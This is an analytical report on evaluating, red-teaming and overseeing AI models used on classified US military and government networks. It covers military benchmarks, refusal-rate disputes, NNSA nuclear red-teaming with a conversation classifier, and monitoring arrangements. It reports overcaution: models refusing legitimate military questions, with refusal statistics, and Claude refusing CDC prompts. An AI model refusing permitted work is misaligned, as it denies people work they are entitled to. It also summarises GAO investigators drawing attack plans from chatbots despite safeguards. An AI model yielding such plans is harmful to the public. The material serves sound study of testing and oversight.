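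At first the researchers judged progress by reading the answers to a standard set of prompts. Later they built MilBench, a collection of multiple-choice tests. Four tests have 10,000 items each, drawn from an earlier military language benchmark, with tasks such as filling in a missing word. A fifth test has 577 exam questions from West Point and the Army's staff college. The staff college questions came from online study guides and were out of date.

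| Model | Army exams | Missing word | Next sentence | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, version 1 | 31.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 | 36.1 |
| TRACLM, version 2 | 57.7 | 51.2 | 65.3 | 52.2 |
| TRACLM, version 3 | 69.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 66.2 | 75.1 | 62.7 |
| Mixtral | 70.3 | 76.6 | 57.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |

The average includes two general tests. The rise from version 1 to version 3 overstates what Army text contributed, since Ruiz and Sell also switched to a better base model each time. Mistral 7B Instruct is a fairer comparison because it shares version 3's base model. Version 3 beat it by nine points on the exams, or about 52 questions, which is a real gain. But Llama 3, a general model with no special Army training, did slightly better still on the exams, by a margin small enough to be chance. An office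 would have found it hard to choose between months of local training and waiting for the next general model.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked Zephyr, a general model, and TRACLM about supplying an armoured brigade with Class III and Class V items. Zephyr said these were consumables and repair parts, while TRACLM correctly said they were fuel and ammunition. A crowd worker rating the answers would probably miss Zephyr's mistake, but any Army supply sergeant would notice it, with or without a clearance.

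Even specialists can miss a wrong word in a fluent answer. Ruiz and Sell say TRACLM perfectly recalled the Army's eight principles of sustainment, but its list included "awareness" where the Army's 2019 doctrine publication on sustainment appears to have "integration".

TRACLM was not trained on preference labels. Ruiz and Sell planned to try preference training later, but wrote that they would first have to build examples from recorded conversations with earlier versions. They also kept MilBench's questions private so that nobody could train a model on the answers, and they planned no public leaderboard because one might show adversaries which models answer best. These precautions are sensible, but they both stop outsiders from checking the scores.

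The model had limits that would matter in the submarine office. It could handle about 3,000 words at a time, so a nine-page report might not fit, and its output contained more fabricated information as it approached that limit. Its answers sometimes named OpenAI as its creator, because the researchers had not removed such statements from the general training pairs. This error was harmless, but the same outside data could have introduced a less obvious one.

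### Models tested by veterans and officers

EdgeRunner AI, which sells models for use on soldiers' own devices, took a similar approach on a larger scale. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by company staff, describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers about it, and a third accepted, repaired or rejected them. The fine-tuned model can run on a good laptop without a network connection.

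People became involved at the testing stage, when three Army officers with more than 45 years' combined experience vetted three sets of questions and answers, and one former Army cyber expert wrote a fourth set without AI help. The table compares the model's errors with GPT-5's when both used a medium amount of reasoning.

| Subject | Questions | Human contribution | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's |
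|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and combat arms | 180 | Three officers vetted | 27% fewer, not significant |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Three officers vetted | 32% more, not significant |
| Cyber operations | 142 | One expert wrote | 39% more, not significant |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Three officers vetted | 5% fewer, significant |

In twelve comparisons with GPT-5 across three levels of reasoning, EdgeRunner's model won three, lost two and tied seven. The company describes this as parity. The result is impressive for a model small enough to run on a laptop, but "tied" only means that the test did not show a significant difference. On the cyber questions, the standard error was larger than the 39 percent gap. The model also made significantly more mistakes than GPT-5 on combat medicine when both reasoned at length, which would matter to a medic deciding whether to rely on it.

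The officers vetted the questions and reference answers, and an AI judge then graded each model's answer by comparing it with the reference. This uses scarce experts efficiently, because the same questions and reference answers can be used to test every later model. The vetting still took a lot of reading, since the three sets contain 5,626 questions and one person spending a minute on each would need 94 hours. The method only suits questions that official doctrine answers, so it could not be used to decide which of two accurate summaries is more useful to an admiral.

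Both projects used machines to write and check the training questions, and a handful of people with military experience supplied or vetted the tests. Neither paper reports using military staff's preference labels to train the model. Both teams worked with unclassified or public material, so they could have used far more raters than they did. A shortage of cleared people therefore cannot explain their reliance on synthetic questions, which were much cheaper.

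### The plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data (section 1) became public in March 2026, when a defence official described it to MIT Technology Review. Until then, models on classified networks had only retrieved documents to answer users' questions, which left their weights unchanged.

Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work. According to The Decoder, the department would first test how well models performed with unclassified data.

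That first trial is a reasonable check on whether the software works and whether training helps at all, but it would be weaker evidence about the classified stage. The experiments on public preference data showed that what a reward model learns from one dataset often carries over badly to another, and secret reports differ from open ones in their sources, style and subjects. If the trial used uncleared specialists as raters and the later training used a few cleared analysts, the raters would change at the same time as the data, and a drop in quality could come from either change.

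Government ownership of the data determines who may reuse the labels, which matters when vendors change, but not who makes them. If company staff will rarely see the data, the department needs its own staff, or cleared contractors like those who label imagery, to write example answers and compare outputs. The published descriptions of the plan do not include the number of people assigned to this work.

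The infrastructure has grown since March. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the two companies would run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for highly classified work. Vincent's report in September described wider use of several companies' models on classified systems but did not mention training on classified data. Officials may have started such training without announcing it.

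### One model and many compartments

Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, has pointed out that a model trained on secrets from several groups within the government could reveal one group's information to users from another. Even if all the users held Top Secret clearances, not all of them would have a need to know that information.

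The risk comes from how a model stores what it learns. A document system can check a user's name against an access list before it opens a file. When a model learns a fuelling schedule, the schedule is spread across its weights with everything else, so there is no separate file to restrict. An officer working on something unrelated might ask which ports are busy in March, get an answer that draws on the submarine compartment, and not realise that he has read something he shouldn't have.

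Raters would have the same problem. The five submarine analysts could not safely label the outputs of a model trained on ten compartments, since any output might contain a secret from one of the other nine. Strictly, only people on all ten access lists could label them, and there may be very few such people, who are likely to be senior officials with no time for labelling.

An agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment, which has become fairly cheap. Ruiz and Sell describe QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights on top of a compressed model and can adapt a model with 70 billion weights on consumer graphics cards. The agency could keep one shared model, trained on nothing secret, and give each compartment its own set of extra weights. Those weights would never leave the compartment, so nothing could leak through them. But each set would learn from only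 one compartment's raters. The submarine office would again have only five analysts and 5,000 labels a year, and no other office's labels would dilute any bias those analysts shared.

A classifier could also block outputs that mention the port, but it would have to recognise paraphrases and partial hints, and whoever built it would need to know the secrets it was meant to protect.

An agency could also train a model only on preference labels about style. The model may then learn less of the reports' content than one trained to reproduce their text. Before relying on that difference, the agency would have to measure it by trying to extract secrets from the model. Until then, letting the model look up only documents that the user is already allowed to open is safer than training on them.

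### The dispute over refusal rates

In September 2026 The Intercept published documents from its lawsuit over military AI contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages about agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The prototypes built under these agreements became the basis for tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

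*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated contract labelled P00003 called for "mission models", special versions of OpenAI's technology for the military, to have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they should rarely decline to do what a user asks. According to Biddle, a separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded version of the contract with that label on 6 February 2026.

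OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft by the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final agreement does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company.

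There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the department needed more time. But two parties that would both know have denied on the record that it was the signed version, and agencies do release the wrong version of a document by mistake. The complete signed contract would settle the question, though nobody disputes that the department made the request.

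The meaning of the request is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the request was a response to ordinary commercial models turning down legitimate military work. Anthropic advertises that its Claude Gov models, made for national security customers, "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

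Some evidence supports the milder complaint. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), also from EdgeRunner, Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might wrongly classify as unsafe. The main author of the questions was a Special Forces veteran of 20 years. The company also used language models to write 1,500 variations on these questions.

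| Model | Answered, veterans' questions | Refused, veterans' questions | Answered, AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 86.7% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 85.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 15.9% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 20.7% |

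The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or claimed a lack of information. The last two rows compare gpt-oss-20b with EdgeRunner 20B, the same model after training on 1.6 million military records, including Army doctrine. EdgeRunner 20B refused almost exactly as often as the original. An office that fine-tuned a commercial model on its own reports might likewise find that the original developer's decisions about refusals still applied.

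The models ranked in much the same order on the synthetic variations as on the veterans' questions, with a correlation above 0.9, but every model appeared more willing to answer the variations. For an agency with few cleared experts, synthetic questions may be good enough for choosing between models but may lead it to underestimate how often the chosen model will refuse.

The veterans chose questions likely to cause trouble, so these percentages do not show how often models would refuse soldiers' requests in ordinary work. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, found very few refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent of the ARMOR questions, compared with 25.8 percent of the veterans'. A contract that demanded minimal refusals without specifying the questions would therefore be almost impossible to enforce.

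### What raters would learn to reward

A target for refusals would affect the model partly through its raters. Suppose the office instructs raters to prefer an answer to a refusal, and they do so in 90 of 100 pairs. By the Bradley-Terry formula, answers then score about 2.2 points higher than refusals. If the starting model refuses half of such requests, then at the theoretical optimum the trained model will refuse 10 percent of them with a penalty strength, β, of 1, and about 1 percent with a β of 0.5. It will also refuse less often on requests that no rater considered.

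A lower refusal rate is what the office wants if every refusal was a mistake. But suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests should be refused, for example because the user has no right to the information or the action would break the laws of war. A model that refuses 40 of these and 60 of the other 950 has a refusal rate of 10 percent. If training cuts the rate to 2 percent, the model refuses only 20 requests. Even if all 20 refusals are correct, the model now complies with 30 requests it should have refused, up from 10, so it is more dangerous despite its lower refusal rate.

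A single rate also combines different kinds of refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues sensibly separated refusing to answer from saying "I don't know". The distinction matters for a third set of questions, which an AI wrote from scratch, because many of them had no answer. One asked for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier. DeepSeek R1 answered 67 percent of this set and said it lacked information in under 2 percent of cases. On questions like these, a high answer rate may mean that the model makes things up. If an analyst asks for a fuel tonnage that a report doesn't give, the model should say the figure is missing, but raters told to reward answers will teach it to supply one.

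The benchmark may also miss some refusals. Its software first searches each response for phrases such as "I can't", and an AI judge classifies only the responses that contain one. A response that changes the subject without using such a phrase could therefore be counted as an answer. Three AI judges agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time, but the company had not yet compared their classifications with human judgements. The benchmark also counts answers whether or not they are correct.

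FitzGerald and colleagues argue that closed military models should aim for zero refusals, since a soldier with a legitimate question in a dangerous place needs an answer. Their argument is strong for the veterans' questions, which the team collected because the questions were legitimate, but weaker for a model in general use, where nobody has screened the requests. EdgeRunner wrote in its own 2025 paper that its models must also respect the laws of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and some requests will conflict with those. *ARMOR 2025* found that refusals, though rare, tended to cluster around high-stakes matters such as the treatment of detainees and when forces may open fire.

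An office could give its raters a better instruction than "prefer answers": first decide whether the request deserved an answer and whether the report contained one, and only then compare the two responses. The office would track separate error rates for wrongful refusals and wrongful answers. With 5,000 labels a year and perhaps 1 percent of requests being difficult, it would see about 50 difficult cases a year, enough to notice a serious problem but not a subtle one. The five naval analysts may also be the wrong people to judge these cases, because whether a model should refuse to help select a target is often a legal question. The office would have to find a military lawyer to add to the access list.

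## Red-teaming by cleared testers

A tester without classified knowledge who gets a model to write about nuclear weapons may not know whether the text is dangerous, wrong, or something any physics student would learn. For subjects like this, AI companies need testers who have that knowledge. In the best-documented case, those testers work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

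### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could use it to help develop a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They worked in a Top Secret environment, where Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading commercial model before. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, later told Wired that NNSA had kept testing successive Claude models and sending feedback (reprinted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*).

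A private company could hardly have done this alone. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, though the courts have never settled how far that binds private citizens. Uncleared testers who succeeded might end up with text they had no right to keep, and would be unable to confirm that it was correct.

Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because they were sensitive, so the public does not know how often Claude gave a dangerous answer or whether later versions did better.

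### From secret tests to a shareable list

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations, which it announced in 2025.

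Checking the classifier was harder, because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They settled on synthetic prompts (see section 4). Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate harmful and benign prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran these through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

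Once the list exists, this takes little of the cleared staff's time. If checking one label takes a minute, one person can check 300 in five hours. Most of the cleared staff's work went into the year of red-teaming, and other companies can benefit from that work too. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

But the list contains only what NNSA could release. As with the imitation reports in section 4, any warning signs that are secret would be missing from both the classifier and Anthropic's test. NNSA could measure the gap by running the classifier on secret prompts inside its own network, but neither organisation has published such a test.

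Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise is mostly for show. According to her employer, the AI Now Institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. But a model might help someone build a weapon without knowing any secrets, by explaining and combining public facts. The original science is about 80 years old, and much of it is public. NNSA's findings are the best evidence on this point, but they are secret. The agency wrote a list, which suggests that its staff saw something worth watching for, though an agency responsible for preventing proliferation might have written one anyway.

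### What 96 percent accuracy means

In preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct. Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were of each kind, but these three figures are enough to work out the proportions. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful:

0.948h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962

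h = 0.038 / 0.052 = 0.73

About 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful, or roughly 220 harmful and 80 benign prompts in a set of 300.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier wrongly labeled 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations benign, or about a dozen prompts. With a sample this size, the true miss rate on similar prompts could be about 3 to 9 percent.

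The test found no false positives, but it used only 80 benign prompts, so it can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7 percent. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of benign prompts, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 80 of them is (1 − f)^80, which is still 5 percent when f is 0.037.

A rate like that matters a lot when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one real conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Of a million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the classifier would catch about 95. The table shows how many benign conversations it would also flag.

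| False-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

At the highest false-alarm rate, reviewers would have to read about 390 flagged conversations for every harmful one. The actual rate is probably much lower, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and should be easy to recognize as harmless, but the test can't show how much lower. To show that at least half of the flagged conversations were harmful, Anthropic would need to test about 32,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

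The overall accuracy figure barely measures this, because it depends on the mix of prompts. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99 percent accurate.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events, though Anthropic did not say how many. A second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current affairs. A second stage like this can make a poor first stage usable. If it removed 99 percent of the 37,000 false alarms and kept every real one, about 20 percent of the remaining alarms would be real.

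Anthropic also ran a blind test of the classifier by accident. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, gave Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than results from prompts written to test the classifier, though Anthropic did not say how many prompts the red-teamers used or whether the classifier missed any.

Much of the remaining work doesn't need cleared staff. Almost anyone can confirm that a question about a news story is harmless, so a company could have uncleared staff label thousands of ordinary conversations and leave the doubtful ones to NNSA.

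### Classified testing at the American and British institutes

NNSA covers one subject. The main American body for testing commercial models more generally is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, as the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) describes the change in terminology in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

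OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with new agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do, not only what it refuses to do. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST did not say how many testers there are or how many of the evaluations involved classified material.

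The centre's leadership has been unsettled. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was director for four days before officials reportedly pushed him out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall replaced him. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Losing three senior people would be hard for a small group of specialists, though none of this shows that the tests got worse.

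The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models before release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. Joint testing is useful because a second team may catch what the first one missed. The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish selected results but withhold its detailed methods and anything sensitive for national security.

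### A benchmark that outsiders cannot see

American policy moved towards secrecy in June 2026, when the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

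A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One obvious reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers.

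In his *CAISI Letter* to the White House, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed to CAISI's public evaluations of DeepSeek's models, which described security weaknesses that businesses could then avoid. This is a good example but an easy case, since the government has less reason to protect a Chinese company's models than an unreleased American model.

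The framework for voluntary testing has also stayed secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

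Secrecy has left the public with two differing accounts of a test of Anthropic's Mythos model. In June Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed this claim to the head of the NSA. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a milder account from an unnamed official, who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this didn't mean it could have exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

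The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

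Using cleared assessors seems a sensible way to get a second opinion without declassifying anything. But they would still come from the cleared population and depend on government sponsors, so they might share some of the NSA's assumptions. Their work would also take up part of a 30-day window. The Federation considers the extra time and cost manageable.

Testers can also publish results while keeping the test data private. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Experts curated its 600 chemistry questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67 percent. When models recognised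 that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it anyway. Scale kept the test data private, as Ruiz and Sell did with MilBench, so readers have to trust Scale and its reviewers about the quality of the questions.

Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported in November that investigators from another part of the government, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards. The GAO's published findings let the public learn that the safeguards failed without seeing the plans.

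### Two hundred people and three medical chatbots

The Defense Department has also tried red-teaming with a much wider pool of testers. Its Chief Digital and AI Office ran a pilot on military medicine with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. The tasks were unclassified, so the office could invite people for their expertise rather than their clearances. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the programme aimed to bring in "a wide variety of perspectives and disciplines".

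More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the department's announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, paid a bounty to people who found faults.

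That is about four findings per person, but the total is hard to interpret. The announcement called them "potential" findings, and several people may have reported the same fault. Nobody can work out how often the models failed without knowing the number of attempts. Still, summarising a clinical note is quite like summarising a naval report. A model that leaves out a doctor's "possible" may well leave out an analyst's "probably", and a nurse can spot such omissions without a security clearance.

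Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department also planned to turn the pilot's work into repeatable test datasets for evaluating future models. A hospital or a rival vendor could use such a dataset to run the same test and see whether it got the same result. Nobody outside NNSA and Anthropic can repeat the nuclear tests.

### Few who know, or many who try

Cleared testers can recognise a dangerous answer, and a wide pool of testers tries more kinds of attack. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much each advantage matters. Suppose that testers work independently and that each has a 1 percent chance of drawing a particular bad answer out of a model. If only an expert would see that the answer is dangerous, suppose that a cleared tester recognises it 90 percent of the time and an uncleared tester 2 percent.

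| Testers | Chance of finding a danger that only experts recognise | Chance of finding a fault that anyone would recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cleared | 4% | 5% |
| 200 uncleared | 4% | 87% |
| 200 uncleared, with cleared experts reading every transcript | 84% | 87% |

The large pool is far better at finding an obvious fault. Both pools are bad at finding a hidden danger on their own, because the small pool rarely draws out the answer and the large pool rarely notices it. Combining them works much better. Reading all 200 transcripts at ten an hour would take the experts 20 hours.

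The first row may underestimate cleared testers, because they may know what real adversaries are looking for, which could make them much more likely to ask the right question. If each had a 20 percent chance of drawing out the dangerous answer, five of them would find it 67 percent of the time. The last row is optimistic, because the design effect from section 2 applies to testers too, and 200 people who think alike may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

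The combination suits a public model, where the prompts are harmless to share and only the answers might be dangerous, but the organisers would still need a secure way to handle any transcript that turned out to contain a secret. It is less suitable for the submarine office, whose prompts contain Secret reports that outsiders can't read. The office could still give outsiders the original commercial model and a set of invented or declassified reports, and ask them to look for ordinary faults such as leaving out a report's uncertainty, making up figures and treating forged documents as real. Its five analysts could then spend their time on faults that show up only with real reports. If the office had fine-tuned its model on those reports, the analysts would also have to repeat the outsiders' tests on the fine-tuned version.

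### How much the Pentagon should say

The Pentagon's reluctance to discuss testing became a subject of dispute in 2025. After the department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that July, a reporter asked the Chief Digital and AI Office what it had done to establish that the models could be trusted for military work. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices", then declined to answer follow-up questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

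Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the department's Joint AI Center, called the answer a missed opportunity. He said that in that job he had refused to discuss sensitive details, but "I owe it to people to talk about this". He thought the department should simply have said that it would work closely with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, because the government could do much more with the weights than with access to the model alone.

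Khlaaf's complaint was more serious. She inferred that nobody had assessed the models properly, arguing that proper testing usually takes much longer than the contracts had allowed and noting that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing. She said that military and safety-critical systems have always needed an independent assessment of the maker's claims, and that calling a project experimental does not remove the risk.

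Testing may have taken place without the official mentioning it, since officials often say little about work they have done. But the official said that risks would be assessed later, during prototyping, and did not claim that anyone had vetted the models before the awards. Waiting until then may be reasonable if nobody relies on the prototype, but not if analysts are already using it. Shanahan suspected that people in the Pentagon were using such models without permission.

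Of the four companies, only Anthropic replied. It said it carries out "rigorous safety testing" and cited public leaderboards and an international certificate for managing AI responsibly. The certificate covers how a company runs its processes and does not show whether a model gives correct answers about a foreign navy. Anthropic also said it does not share its model weights.

Shanahan's distinction between sensitive details and the fact of testing looks right. The department could publish how many testers it used and for how long, who employed them, which version they tested and how many serious faults remained, while keeping the prompts and answers secret. It would need to be careful with some totals, because an adversary would learn from a high failure rate on one subject where to try. But the department had already released figures of this kind in January 2025, when it announced the number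 of testers, models and findings in its medical pilot.

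## Contracts and court filings on who reviews classified outputs

Contract papers and court filings from 2026 describe two ways for the government and a developer to share the work of noticing errors by a model in use on a classified network. A third possibility is that government staff do all of this work.

| | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models | Government staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees outputs | Users and contractors, but not Anthropic | Users, and possibly some cleared OpenAI staff | Users, their supervisors and inspectors |
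| Who can correct the model | Anthropic, but only by supplying a new one | OpenAI, which can also update its classifiers | The department, if it can retrain its own copy |
| Who can report a problem | Users and the department | Users, the department and OpenAI's staff on site | Users, contractors' employees and inspectors |

### A developer that sees nothing

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude Gov models through contractors' platforms in March 2025. A year later it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and the company sued. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, that once Claude was running on classified systems, the company had "no visibility into how it is used" and no technical means to disable or alter it. Anthropic also said it could not operate or read any monitoring system attached to the model.

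In a parallel case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov did have a monitor, which recorded a risk score for prompts. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. A government reviewer might use such scores to decide which conversations to read. But the scores rate prompts, so they would not reveal a wrong answer to a harmless request.

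Anthropic's role was to supply the model to the department or a contractor, and did not include seeing how anyone used it. The company therefore had no access to the outputs, even though the department had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic could correct a fault only by training a replacement model. Cloud providers and the department then tested each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitated real work and comparing its answers with people's answers and a baseline. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Such tests are valuable, but as with the nuclear classifier in section 6, finding no faults doesn't rule out uncommon ones. A model that made no mistakes on 1,000 test prompts could still make about 300 in 100,000 uses, and someone would have to find those after deployment.

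Only the department and its contractors could report Claude's errors. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the contract dispute, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Claude may well have performed very well, but users might also have missed its errors or been unable to describe a Secret output to people outside the network.

The court record includes one case in which feedback worked. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government and its partners to fix it. Refusals are easy to notice, but an analyst in the submarine office may never find out that a summary left out a "probably".

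### A developer that keeps a role

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks at the end of February 2026, as the department was breaking with Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the department may use the company's models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates classifiers that check for three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. These checks are practical in a data centre because OpenAI's software can sit between the user and the model, whereas a copy of the model on a drone could run without that software.

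OpenAI also says it keeps full control of its safety software and could end the contract if the government broke the terms. An addition in March excluded the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. If the submarine office belonged to one of those agencies, these arrangements would not apply to it.

Biddle found a contract amendment dated 27 February that allows OpenAI's cleared engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer on site could hear a complaint directly and, with the necessary access, look at the faulty output. That would remove the main obstacle to fixing faults on air-gapped systems.

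The role of the cleared safety researchers is much less clear. "In the loop" often means that a person takes part in each decision, but OpenAI says only that its researchers will "help improve systems over time". The phrase leaves several practical questions open:

- How many researchers are there, and which networks and compartments can they enter?
- Do they read individual prompts and outputs, or only totals and alerts from the classifiers?
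- Who chooses what they read?
- Can they stop a use they think is dangerous, or only advise against it?
- If the department disagrees with them, whom can they tell, and may they tell OpenAI's uncleared managers?

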